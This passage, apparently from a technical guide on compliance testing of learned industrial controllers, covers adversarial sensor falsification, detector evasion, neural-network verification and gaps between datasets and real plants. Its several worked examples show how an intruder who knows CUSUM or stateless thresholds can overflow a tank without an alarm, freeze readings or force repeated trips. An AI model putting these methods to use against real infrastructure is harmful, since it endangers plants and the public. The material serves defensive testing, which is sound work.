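xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, κ(xₜ + vₜ), wₜ), with ‖vₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step

The attacker chooses the whole sequence v₀, v₁, v₂, … to minimise the controller's total reward, which is the score the controller learned to maximise. This is the wrong target for a compliance test, because a controller rewarded for saving energy could score well while the tank overflows. The tester should instead have the attacker try to cause a physical failure.

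A usable failure criterion specifies a variable, a limit and, where it matters, a duration. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives language-model agents access to a simulated plant's controller, has good examples. In one task, the temperature must exceed 130 °C for at least 30 seconds. In another, the water level must exceed 85% while the water is hotter than 60 °C, again for 30 seconds. The Tennessee Eastman process comes with six safety constraints, including limits on reactor pressure and temperature, that a tester can use unchanged. The tester must take the values from the simulator's true state, since the historian may contain values the attacker has falsified.

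The search also needs a score that changes gradually as the system approaches failure. A yes-or-no result, such as whether the tank overflowed, gives an optimiser no direction, so the tester can maximise the tank's peak actual level and check afterwards whether it passed the rim.

If the tester has a differentiable simulator and access to the controller, gradient descent can optimise the whole sequence. Otherwise testers often use a shortcut that looks at one step at a time and picks the falsification that changes the controller's output the most:

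maximise ‖κ(xₜ + vₜ) − κ(xₜ)‖

Choosing the false sensor reading that most changes the controller's command at each step takes little compute, but it ignores where the process is going. For a simple level controller, a reading 1 mm too high changes the valve command about as much as one 1 mm too low, so the attack may not keep pushing in the same direction, and its effects on the tank may cancel out. Passing this test alone is therefore weak evidence that the controller of a slow process is robust. When gradients aren't available, a better option is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) does. The attacker's environment is the finished controller and the plant, and its actions are the false readings.

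### The state-adversarial formulation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this kind of attack its standard mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Their state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν, who replaces the true state s with a false one:

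- The adversary picks ν(s) from B(s), the set of permitted falsifications of s.
- The controller acts on what it sees, with probabilities π(a | ν(s)).
- The plant moves to its next state from the true s, with probabilities p(s′ | s, a).

B(s) is the perturbation budget for the controller's observations. Other work on robust reinforcement learning keeps the observations accurate and changes the physics, for example by making a load heavier. A claim that a controller is "robust" can refer to either kind of change.

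For a fixed controller, Zhang and colleagues prove that a standard iterative calculation converges on the controller's value under the worst permitted adversary. This helps testers, who always work with a fixed controller, but designers have a harder problem. In a three-state example, an adversary who swaps the states leaves the normally optimal controller with no reward, while a controller that acts at random still gets some. In some cases, no controller is best in every state. A standard could therefore set a limit on the excursion, but it couldn't sensibly require the most robust controller possible.

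The paper also limits how much an attacker can cost:

loss of value ≤ α · (largest change in the controller's action probabilities)

where α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·(largest possible reward), and γ is the weight that each step gives to the next. With the common choice γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. But the loss can't exceed 200 times the largest reward in any case, so the bound tells a tester something only if falsification shifts the probabilities by less than about 1%. For a controller that always gives the same command for the same reading, any change of command counts as a shift of 100%, and the bound is useless. Its value lies in training, where it justifies a penalty on controllers whose actions change sharply between neighbouring states.

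The analysis also assumes an adversary without memory, whose falsification depends only on the current state. The tank attack violates this assumption because a rule such as "the error may grow by at most 1 mm per second" depends on the previous error. Testers can fix this by treating the current error as part of the state and letting the attacker choose only the next change to it. On the design side, Xu (2026) trains controllers against falsifications that are linked over time and estimates both the resulting safety cost and the lost reward.

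### A wind farm and other recent tests

In the most informative recent experiment, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, 2026) simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other, with a learned controller that turns them slightly out of the wind. Turning the front turbine can steer its wake away from the rear one and raise the total power output.

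The attacker was another learned agent, which saw the true state and could falsify measurements of wind speed by up to 4 m/s, wind direction by up to 10°, and each turbine's angle by up to 20° and power by up to 0.5 MW. Each error started at zero and could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 10 seconds, so it took at least 100 seconds to reach full size. Each trial lasted 2,000 seconds.

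The researchers measured power against a baseline that doesn't steer the wakes. Their best controller, trained in an "arms race" against a series of attackers, still produced 7.9% more than the baseline in its worst case. The other two controllers they compared produced 32% and 39% less than the baseline in their worst cases. One of those two had trained with ordinary sensor noise, including constant errors as large as the attacker's, so training on random errors didn't protect it as well as training against an attacker protected the best controller.

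The 7.9% is probably too favourable, because it comes from five wind conditions and the strongest attackers the study produced. In the arms race, attackers consistently beat the controllers they had trained against, so a compliance test should train a fresh attacker against the finished controller. It should also keep the old attackers, since some later ones did less harm to a conventional controller than the first did. The learned controllers also lost some of their earlier abilities. After nine rounds, one could no longer run the farm properly with true readings, so a maker who adds adversarial training has to repeat the ordinary performance tests.

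A 39% loss of power costs money but injures nobody. Much of the published work on learned controllers also tends to measure performance, reporting lost reward or efficiency rather than a pressure or level. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) attacks a learned controller for a building's battery in CityLearn, an energy simulator, and judges the result by electricity consumption. The paper acknowledges that causing a blackout would require attacking many buildings or one very large consumer. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies the state-adversarial formulation to power grids, where a voltage outside its limits would be a natural failure criterion.

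Damage can also build up while the process stays within its limits. In *Baiting AI* (2026), a learned attacker changes only the timing of permitted commands in an industrial process. The stealthy version makes actuators switch more often and slightly lowers throughput and quality. A tester who expects this kind of attacker should record peak values and also count valve and pump cycles.

For some controllers, a proof can replace a search. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), for instance, reports a formal safety margin of 2.003 °C for a learned heating and cooling controller.

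All these tests rely on a simulator, and poisoned data can corrupt the simulator along with the controller. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers an attacker who alters only the records engineers use to design the controller. The attacker aims to make the real plant unstable, whichever design method the engineers use. If the tester fits the simulator to the same records, the controller may look stable in the test. At least part of the simulator's data should therefore come from another source, such as new measurements from the plant.

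### Damage against false alarms

The tank example left out detectors. Suppose that the tank has flow meters the intruder can't reach, and that a detector predicts each reading from the previous one and the measured flows. The prediction already includes the true rise in the level, so the residual is the change in the sensor's error, which is 1 mm every second.

A stateless detector compares each residual with a threshold and keeps no record of it. With a threshold of 5 mm, it never flags the attack. An intruder who knows the threshold can speed the attack up to 5 mm per second and, if the pump can fill that fast, flood the tank in 100 seconds.

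A stateful detector accumulates small deviations. The common CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum) keeps a running total S, adds each residual r and subtracts an allowance δ for ordinary noise:

S_new = max(0, S_old + |r| − δ)

With an allowance of 0.5 mm and an alarm above 20 mm, the original attack sets off the alarm after about 40 seconds, with the water at 2.04 m. An intruder who knows these settings can falsify the reading by 20.5 mm at once and then add 0.5 mm per second. The water still reaches the rim without an alarm, but it takes about 960 seconds.

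The usual detection rate is meaningless against an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold, because it is always zero. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed plotting the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. That average is the length of an attack-free recording divided by the number of alarms in it. Each threshold gives one point, and the tester computes a new attack for every threshold. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one is the one that allows the smaller deviation.

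Urbina and colleagues compared a stateless test with CUSUM on SWaT, where a tank's controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 m and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. The attacker therefore had to create a gap of 0.3 m between the true and reported levels. Across 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each, the stateless test prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented one with a false alarm every 170 minutes. That figure is rough because the eight-hour attack-free recording can have contained only about three alarms. It would also mean eight or nine false alarms a day from a single tank, which they consider tolerable but operators monitoring fifty tanks would not.

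In another stage of the testbed, the attacker tried to push the water's pH below 5, which damages membranes and pipes. The attacker succeeded against all three detection models, taking over five minutes against the best and less than three against the other two. The operator can therefore also use the graph to see how much time something other than the detector has to notice the attack.

The measure may understate the danger from an attacker who is willing to trigger some alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarms from "hidden" ones, which raise alarms only as often as the detector raises false ones. Operators used to a false alarm every three hours might not recognize an attack that adds one more every three hours. A thorough tester would draw a separate curve for each kind of attack.

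The curve also depends on the controller. In simulations of an electricity grid, Urbina and colleagues found that integral action gradually corrected for attacks on the actuators, because the controller still received the true frequency. It made no lasting difference when sensor readings were falsified. A curve measured with a conventional controller can't simply be reused after switching to a learned one.

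No single test set-up is suited to measuring both false alarms and the damage an attack causes. Real plant data give the most realistic false-alarm rate, but testers cannot freely attack a working plant. Simulation allows any attack but gives unreliable false-alarm rates. Hardware-in-the-loop tests have the same drawback because the process is still simulated. Testers can sensibly measure false alarms on the plant's own records and damage in simulation, provided the detector has the same settings in both.

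### Whether independent protection makes this irrelevant

A process-safety engineer could object that the controller's robustness affects production but not safety, because the float switch at 2.4 m cuts off the inflow at 400 seconds whatever the controller does.

The objection is correct for the tank as described. The worst command any controller can give is to open the inlet fully. This has the same effect as an inlet valve that sticks open, a fault the switch should have been designed for anyway. If full flow raises the level by 20 mm per second and the switch and its valve need 10 seconds to stop it, the water rises another 200 mm and spills over the rim. An ordinary valve fault would cause the same spill, so the remedy is a lower or faster switch. Where the protection has its own sensor, logic and valve and can handle the worst possible command, money is better spent testing the protection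 than searching longer for attacks on the model.

Similarly, the attackers in the wind-farm study could not push its conventional controller significantly below the baseline, because false readings affected only the calculation of the steering angle. The turbines still took their basic orientation from the true wind direction, which the attackers couldn't reach. Quick and colleagues note that if the attackers could falsify that direction too, the turbines might turn all the way round.

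A shared sensor removes this advantage. If the high-level trip is software that uses the same level transmitter as the controller, it still receives a reading of 2.0 m when the water is at 2.4 m, and the tank overflows at 500 seconds. The same problem arises when two transmitters share a gateway. Drawings often show the trip as a separate box, so the tester should trace the signal from the sensor to the valve.

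Protection also covers only the hazards its designers considered. The float switch does not prevent the tank from running dry, or stop an intruder who raises the level only to 2.39 m and leaves no room for storm water. Trips with one limit per variable can miss dangerous combinations, such as a level and a temperature that are each acceptable alone. Learned controllers deserve particular attention because they may use combinations of valve positions that no operator or conventional controller has used.

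Some attackers want to trigger the protection itself. According to Urbina and colleagues, a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz in grid frequency triggers mechanisms that disconnect parts of the grid. This protects the equipment, but customers lose power. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) recounts how the 2023 attack on the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, forced operators into manual control. An attacker who can shut down a water supply every night does serious harm even if no tank overflows.

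Frequent trips also reduce the safety margin, because the plant relies on the float switch more often. Suppose the switch sticks on average once in 50 years and technicians test it every year, so that it is stuck about 1% of the time. If the controller needs the switch to prevent an overflow once in ten years, the chance of an overflow in a given year is about 0.1%. If an intruder forces a trip every week, an attack will almost certainly occur while a stuck switch is waiting for its next annual test, and the yearly chance rises to about 2%. Operators tired of the trips may also raise the limit or bypass the switch, which would make the risk much larger.

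The tester should run the worst sequences twice, once with the protection switched off and once with it on. The run without protection gives the peak level and the time to reach it, which show how much the plant relies on the protection. In the run with protection, the tester should record every trip and overflow. The operator should decide beforehand how many trips a year the plant can tolerate.

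## Proving a bound instead of searching for a failure

A failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would have worked. A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no input within the stated budget causes the stated failure. For the invented pump station, the proof is one line: changes of up to 0.5 bar on each reading lower the estimate by at most 0.5 bar, so at a true pressure of 8.6 bar the estimate can't fall below 8.1 bar, and the pump always stops. A neural network has no such simple formula for its worst case, so the tester needs a program, called a verifier, that either proves the bound or finds a counterexample, an input that violates it.

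Verifiers have found failures that ordinary attacks missed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of an annual contest between verifiers. One test set contained failures designed to evade projected gradient descent, the standard attack. A baseline tool using this attack found none, while the winning verifier found 45. For another set, on power grids, the designers chose limits within which a simple version of the attack found nothing, but verifiers found counterexamples in 6 of the 69 cases.

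### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to prove a bound is to push ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5)

The function relu, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose that an output above 0.6 is dangerous. Interval bound propagation takes three steps:

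1. x is between 0 and 1, so relu(x) is also between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so relu(x − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5.
3. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1.

The method therefore gives a range of −0.5 to 1.0, but the true range is 0 to 0.5. Up to x = 0.5, the second term is zero and y equals x. Beyond that point, both terms rise at the same rate, so y stays at 0.5. The output never exceeds the limit of 0.6, but the method can't prove this because its upper bound is 1.0.

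The upper end of 1.0 combines x = 1 in the first term with an x of at most 0.5 in the second, which is impossible for a single input. The method treats the two terms separately, even though both depend on the same x. This makes the range too wide but never too narrow, so any limit it proves is true. In a deep network the excess usually grows from layer to layer, and the result is often "unknown". A tester should record that as an open question, not as a pass or a failure.

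### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

Linear relaxation keeps the connection to x by bounding each term with straight lines. Between 0 and 1, relu(x) is simply x. The second term has a kink at x = 0.5, and two lines enclose it:

a·(x − 0.5) ≤ relu(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5·x

The verifier may choose any slope a from 0 to 1. Subtracting the second term from x gives

0.5·x ≤ y ≤ x − a·(x − 0.5)

The lower bound is now 0, which is exact. The upper bound is still 1.0 with a = 0, but it drops to 0.5 with a = 1, which proves the limit holds. Any slope of at least 0.8 would be enough. Good verifiers adjust these slopes automatically until the bound stops improving.

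A real network can have thousands of kinks, and often no choice of slopes closes every gap. Branch and bound then splits the problem at a kink. In the example, for x up to 0.5, the second term is zero and y = x, which is at most 0.5. For x above 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Neither half contains a kink, so the lines are exact and both halves satisfy the limit.

Splitting also helps plain intervals, though less efficiently. In this example they would need six pieces, one for the lower half and five for the upper. Ten inputs that each needed five pieces would produce nearly ten million combinations. Splitting at kinks can also produce too many cases, since 30 kinks allow over a billion. The bounding step usually prevents this, because the verifier discards every piece whose bound already satisfies the limit and splits only the rest. For ReLU networks, the procedure settles every question in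 principle, but it may take impractically long.

### What current verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Its main track had 24 test sets with 3,373 questions, each about whether a limit holds for a given network and range of inputs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 94% of the questions, proving the limit in 1,982 cases and finding counterexamples in 1,182. The table shows its results on test sets that resemble plant problems or show the limits of the method.

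| Task | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for small controllers | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image networks trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
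| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The first row is closest to predictive maintenance in a plant. The networks read sensor values over a time window and estimate how long a part will last. In the robustness questions, 2 to 16 inputs may change by 5% to 40%, much like the combined budget suggested earlier for plants. But each input is one measurement at one moment. An intruder who falsifies a single sensor for the whole window could change more than 16 inputs, so a tester should group the inputs by sensor before adopting this budget.

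The power-flow networks predict how to run a grid for a given load. Their designers attached a second part that calculates how far a prediction violates the grid's physical limits, such as the power a line can carry. The proof is then about the size of that violation, and a tester could build other physical failure criteria into a network in the same way. The choice of tool matters, since PyRAT, third overall, settled 40 of the 69 questions and SuperSimple, the baseline tool, settled 17.

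A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 bounds for an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of them allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet more than a third of the questions about them are still unresolved. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each. Verifying them originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, but three tools now settle all 186 questions with a time limit of 116 seconds per question. Many soft sensors and small controllers can probably be verified too.

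A plant engineer is unlikely to match the winning tool's results, because its developers choose its settings themselves. SuperSimple's author wrote it partly to show what non-experts can achieve, and it settled 46% of all questions and produced 544 proofs.

### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN had one. A false proof is more serious than a false claim that a limit is broken, because it could put a dangerous model into service rather than just waste some time.

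The competition can't catch every false proof, because a claim that a limit holds stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed that all 200 limits held for the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. Nobody refuted ACT, but the designers had removed most questions for which they could find an adversarial example, and they warned that the set might not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also had ten incorrect results elsewhere, so its perfect score deserves caution. Another tool, SobolBox, may report that a limit holds after only sampling and optimisation, and its author describes such results as unsound.

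A compliance tester should therefore find out how the tool reaches its result and repeat important proofs with a second, independently written verifier. The second tool may also settle questions that the first can't. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, an older comparison, found that leading verifiers complemented each other and that none was consistently best. A better remedy would be a proof that a small separate program can check, which the competition's organisers eventually want to require.

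### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the network's internals altogether. The tester adds random noise to the readings, runs the model many times and takes the majority decision. If the most common decision has probability p, greater than one half, then no change to the readings smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019. It measures the change by its L2 norm.

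Suppose a neural network is used to decide whether the pump should stop, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 bar, and the network outputs "stop" in 90% of the noisy runs. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38 bar. The guarantee covers one reading that is wrong by up to 0.38 bar, or four readings each wrong by up to 0.19 bar.

The tester can only estimate p. If 1,000 runs all return "stop", p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.74 bar. Ten thousand unanimous runs raise R only to 0.96 bar. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original model, so the plant has to run the vote as well. For a controller with a 50-millisecond cycle, 1,000 runs leave 50 microseconds per run unless the hardware runs them in parallel.

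The basic method adds the same noise to every input. This works for images, where all inputs are pixels, but a plant model may read a temperature between 0 and 500 °C, a pH between 0 and 14 and a valve that is either open or closed. Noise of 0.5 hardly affects the temperature, badly distorts the pH and makes no sense for the valve. Scaling every sensor to its range solves only part of the problem. Noise of 5% of the range would be 25 °C and 0.7 pH, and if the plant normally keeps its pH within 0.2 of a target, that noise would hide the normal changes in pH.

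The tester can choose a separate σᵢ for each sensor. The guarantee then covers all changes dᵢ for which

(d₁/σ₁)² + (d₂/σ₂)² + … < (Φ⁻¹(p))²

This solves the problem with units, but not the problem with large changes to a single sensor. To cover a falsification of 3 bar with p = 0.999, the noise on that sensor must have a standard deviation of almost 1 bar, which is too much for a model that has to distinguish 7.9 bar from 8.1 bar.

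A variant by Levine and Feizi suits such attackers better because it hides inputs instead of adding noise. Suppose each run sees 3 of 12 sensors, chosen at random. One falsified sensor appears in a quarter of the runs, so a decision that wins more than 75% of the runs can't lose its majority, however false the reading is. Two falsified sensors affect 45% of the runs, so the decision must win more than 95%. The calculation gives no guarantee against three. The drawback of this method is that the model has to make sensible decisions from any three sensors.

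### Reachability analysis for controllers

Bounding a single command isn't enough for a controller, because the damage builds up over time. Reachability analysis computes every state the plant could reach. It starts with a set of possible states and bounds the controller's commands for all of them. It then uses a model of the plant to calculate the set of states those commands could lead to, and repeats the process from that set. If no set touches the unsafe region, the plant is safe for the period covered.

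Take a tank whose controller corrects a tenth of the gap between the reported level and 2.0 m at every step. An attacker can falsify the reading by v, which is at most 5 cm in either direction. Then

next level = level + 0.1·(2.0 − level − v) = 0.9·level + 0.2 − 0.1·v

If the level starts between 1.9 and 2.1 m, the next one is between 1.905 and 2.095 m. This range lies inside the first, so the same calculation applies to every later step and the level stays between 1.9 and 2.1 m indefinitely. Plain interval arithmetic can't show this because it treats the two appearances of "level" in the first formula as unrelated. It gives a range of 1.885 to 2.115 m after one step, and the range widens with every step. After 14 steps it includes 2.5 m, the rim of the tank in the earlier example. An engineer who saw only this calculation might needlessly redesign the controller.

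The same difficulty appears in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers four tools and 12 benchmarks for neural-network controllers. One of the tools, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, verified 14 of its 23 tasks, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. In one of the undecided tasks, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set grew until it was useless.

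CORA verified a cart that balances a pole only after CORA's developers shrank the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which left about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original starting states. The tick in the results table doesn't show this reduction, but Sasaki and colleagues state it openly.

Training can make a controller much easier to verify. In a robot-navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of uncertain states. Verification tools have also become faster, with *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) noting speed-ups of up to ten times among returning participants.

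These results do not yet extend to a process plant. The benchmarks are vehicles, aircraft, pendulums and similar machines, with at most 12 state variables and no more than 40 seconds of operation, whereas the attackers in the wind-farm study had 2,000 seconds. The benchmark controllers also receive the true state, and most of the uncertainty is in the starting state. A tester has to add the falsification at every step, as in the tank example, which will probably make the sets grow faster.

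For long attacks, a proof like the one for the tank is more promising, because it shows that the plant can't leave a safe set, however long the attack lasts. The safety certificates in the verifier competition work this way, but so far they cover only control tasks with two to six state variables.

### ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It starts from a domain, the set of inputs that the assessment has to cover, and distinguishes four kinds of property. In the terms of the examples above:

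- Stability means that the decision to stop the pump stays the same throughout the domain.
- Sensitivity concerns how far the pressure estimate can move when the readings change.
- Relevance concerns which sensors influence the result, and by how much.
- Reachability concerns whether the system can enter a given state, such as an overflowing tank.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes suitable methods and how to use them over the life of a model, including after deployment. It sets no perturbation budget for a water works and no pass mark, so "assessed according to ISO/IEC 24029-2" means little unless the assessor also states the domain and the property. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act either, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

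### Prove, attack, repair

In *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (2024), Ibn Khedher, Awadid and colleagues from the French institutes IRT SystemX and CEA propose combining proofs with attacks in three stages. The tester first tries to prove the property. If the model is too complex or has too many inputs, the tester attacks it instead. If an attack succeeds, the maker repairs the model by changing its training data, changing the model itself or adding a second model as protection.

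When a proof would take a lot of computation, Ibn Khedher and colleagues advise attacking first, since there is little point in trying to verify a network that a simple attack already defeats. Several verifiers do this automatically. A plant could sensibly run a quick attack, then attempt a proof, then run the full series of attacks on any cases the proof does not settle.

The repair stage needs more care than the paper suggests. It proposes gradient masking as one repair, but this hinders only attacks that rely on the gradient. Training that tightens the provable bounds is a better repair, though it can reduce accuracy. One image network in the 2026 competition, trained this way for fairly large changes, classified 57% of clean images correctly, and its correct answer was provably stable for 35%. Every repair produces a new model, so the maker has to repeat the proof and the attacks.

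The 2024 paper is a proposal with a survey of methods. It left trials on real industrial cases to future work and warned that methods for time series were not advanced enough, a serious gap for plants. PyRAT, a verifier developed at CEA whose creators include two of the paper's four authors, settled 2,679 questions in the 2026 competition, including all 62 on the remaining life of aircraft parts. Those networks work on time series, so the warning no longer holds for small models of this kind, though it may still hold for larger ones.

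### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only attacks that stay within its budget. The tank's controller is safe against errors of up to 5 cm, but an attacker who shifts the reading by 1 mm per second, as in the earlier overflow example, exceeds that limit after 50 seconds.

Many robustness proofs also apply only around particular recorded inputs. A verifier may prove that no permitted falsification causes a failure at any of 1,000 recorded plant states without covering the states between them. A plant usually needs a claim about its whole operating range, such as "at any true pressure of 8.6 bar or more, the pump stops". Such a claim is harder to prove, and a tester who can't prove it should at least state which operating points the proof covers.

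The plant model can be wrong too. The tank calculation has room for an unexpected rise or fall of 5 mm per step, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.1. If storm water adds 8 mm per step, the level can slowly rise to 2.13 m, even though the proof is correct. One test set in the verifier competition replaces the equations of a flying drone with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof of stability then holds for the imitation, and someone still has to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like it.

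Finally, the plant may run a different version of the model from the one the tester verified. Sometimes the tester causes this by simplifying the model to suit the tool. For a test set on database software, the designers replaced a tree of several networks with one larger network because verifiers couldn't handle the switching between them. In a plant, the difference is more likely to come from retraining the model, putting a filter in front of it or converting it to less precise numbers for a small controller.

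Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Ladner and colleagues warn that a result very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network. A tester can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit, for example that the estimate stays above 8.01 bar when the pump stops at 8.00. The margin must exceed any difference the conversion can cause. The tester should also verify the exact file that goes into the controller, with its scaling and filters, and record the file's cryptographic fingerprint so an inspector can check that the plant still runs it.

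## From laboratory datasets to a running plant

The attacks described so far ran on recorded data, in simulators or on small testbeds. A working plant differs from all of these, so the results can overstate or understate how robust a model would be there. The size of the overall error is unknown, but most of the differences bias the results in a fairly clear direction.

### Eleven days in one room

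SWaT, the testbed behind most of the detector results above, fits in a single room, according to *No Need to Know Physics* (2020). Its usual dataset covers 11 days, seven of normal operation and four with attacks, and records 51 sensor readings and actuator states every second. A power plant can have thousands of sensors, as Naito, Taguchi and colleagues point out in *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022).

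*SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 609 papers published up to 2021 that proposed intrusion detectors for industrial systems. The papers used 1.3 datasets on average, and only a third used any public dataset. The two most used public datasets, SWaT and one from a miniature gas pipeline, appear in 20.4% of all the papers. Operators rarely share their own data. Researchers who adjust a method until it works on SWaT partly fit it to SWaT, so its score at any other plant would probably be lower than the published one.

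Seven normal days are also too few to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. Suppose false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, and a detector raises none in T days. A tester can then be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/T per day. For T = 7, that limit is one false alarm every 2.3 days, or about 156 a year.

The share of attacks in the data causes a larger error. On SWaT, where 12% of the test records come from attacks, a detector that catches 85% of attack records and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones would have 92% of its alarms turn out to be real. In a plant that suffers one hour of attack a year, only about 1% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Operators who see 99 false alarms for every real one will soon stop reacting.

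BATADAL, the other dataset in FEVA-ICS, comes from a simulated water network. Simulated valves and meters don't stick or clog unless someone programs them to, so normal operation is more regular than in a real network. A detector can therefore use tighter thresholds, which improve its scores on clean data and make it harder for an attacker to evade detection than it would be in a real plant.

### What the recordings leave out

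Sensor drift and equipment ageing become apparent only in real deployments, as Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues note in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). Even SWaT has changed over time. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* compares one level sensor's readings from 2015 with those from a security exercise in 2020. The mean rose from 0.42 to 0.53, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets had the same distribution. Attacks during the exercise may explain part of the difference.

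Normal behaviour also shifts within the 11 days. *DAICS* (2020) reports that some SWaT devices behave differently in the training and test periods even when there is no attack, and that WADI has the same problem. These shifts cause more false alarms. Earlier researchers dealt with this by adjusting the detector's parameters or leaving out the affected devices.

Naito and colleagues removed two SWaT signals and one WADI signal because the test values strayed far outside the training range at times unrelated to the attacks. They argue that a detector should flag such values, since the training data contains nothing like them, and that counting these alarms as errors would misjudge the method. That is reasonable when comparing algorithms. But a plant operator would still get the alarms, and removing the same signals to avoid them would leave some sensors unmonitored, which an intruder could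 exploit.

Drift can also weaken a detector against attackers. The detector in the invented pump station raises an alarm when a reading differs by more than 0.6 bar from the average of the other three, and at 8.4 bar an attacker needs two sensors to get past it. Suppose drifting sensors cause so many false alarms that the operator raises the threshold to 1.1 bar. An attacker can then lower the first reading alone by 1.1 bar without triggering an alarm. The estimate falls by 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44 bar to 7.96, and the pump keeps running. A laboratory test with the original threshold would have overstated the number of sensors an attacker needs.

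Start-up is often missing from the data. SWaT has one version with the first 30 minutes of start-up and one without, and Naito and colleagues chose the second because the attacks happen only during normal operation. Their version of WADI also omits periods when the plant was unstable. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) found that papers almost never state which version of SWaT they use, so readers often can't tell what the normal data include. Start-up is a good time to attack a real plant because readings change quickly and operators may bypass some trips until the process settles, so leaving it out probably makes models look stronger than they are.

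The model may also have few training records for the conditions that arise when a factory switches products or a water works draws on another source after a storm. Maintenance can have the same effect for a few hours, for example when technicians isolate a pump and the flow takes an unusual route. A robustness result for the old operating points is weak evidence of robustness at the new ones.

Attackers can also exploit missing data. Control software commonly repeats the last good value when a reading fails to arrive, so an intruder who can block messages but not forge them can freeze a pressure reading at 7.9 bar while the true pressure rises. Tests on complete records don't include this attack, so they overstate the model's robustness.

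Laboratory tests leave out human intervention, which is the main omission that makes their results look too bad. A technician who hears the relief valve open can stop the pump by hand, whatever the model estimates. How much this protects a plant depends on what the technician can see and hear on site, because an intruder may falsify the screens too. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, replayed normal readings to operators while it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as Malikussaid and Sutiyo recount.

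### Unrealistic attackers

Laboratory attackers often have access that real intruders would struggle to get. Even the black-box attacker in Ghosh and colleagues' study can query the detector freely or train a surrogate on data statistically similar to the detector's training data. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to plants with different dynamics or tighter access, and they call for research on attacks that need neither queries nor a surrogate. Because this access makes a system look weaker than it would be against most intruders, the attack success rate does not measure the probability of a successful attack on the plant.

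Other studies use attacks that are too few and too simple. SWaT's attacks, 36 by the usual count, were each run once. Lamberts and colleagues consider the dataset nearly useless for testing whether a detector can recognise a particular class of attack. They also note that an attack's effects can continue after it ends, which makes it hard to say which records a detector should flag.

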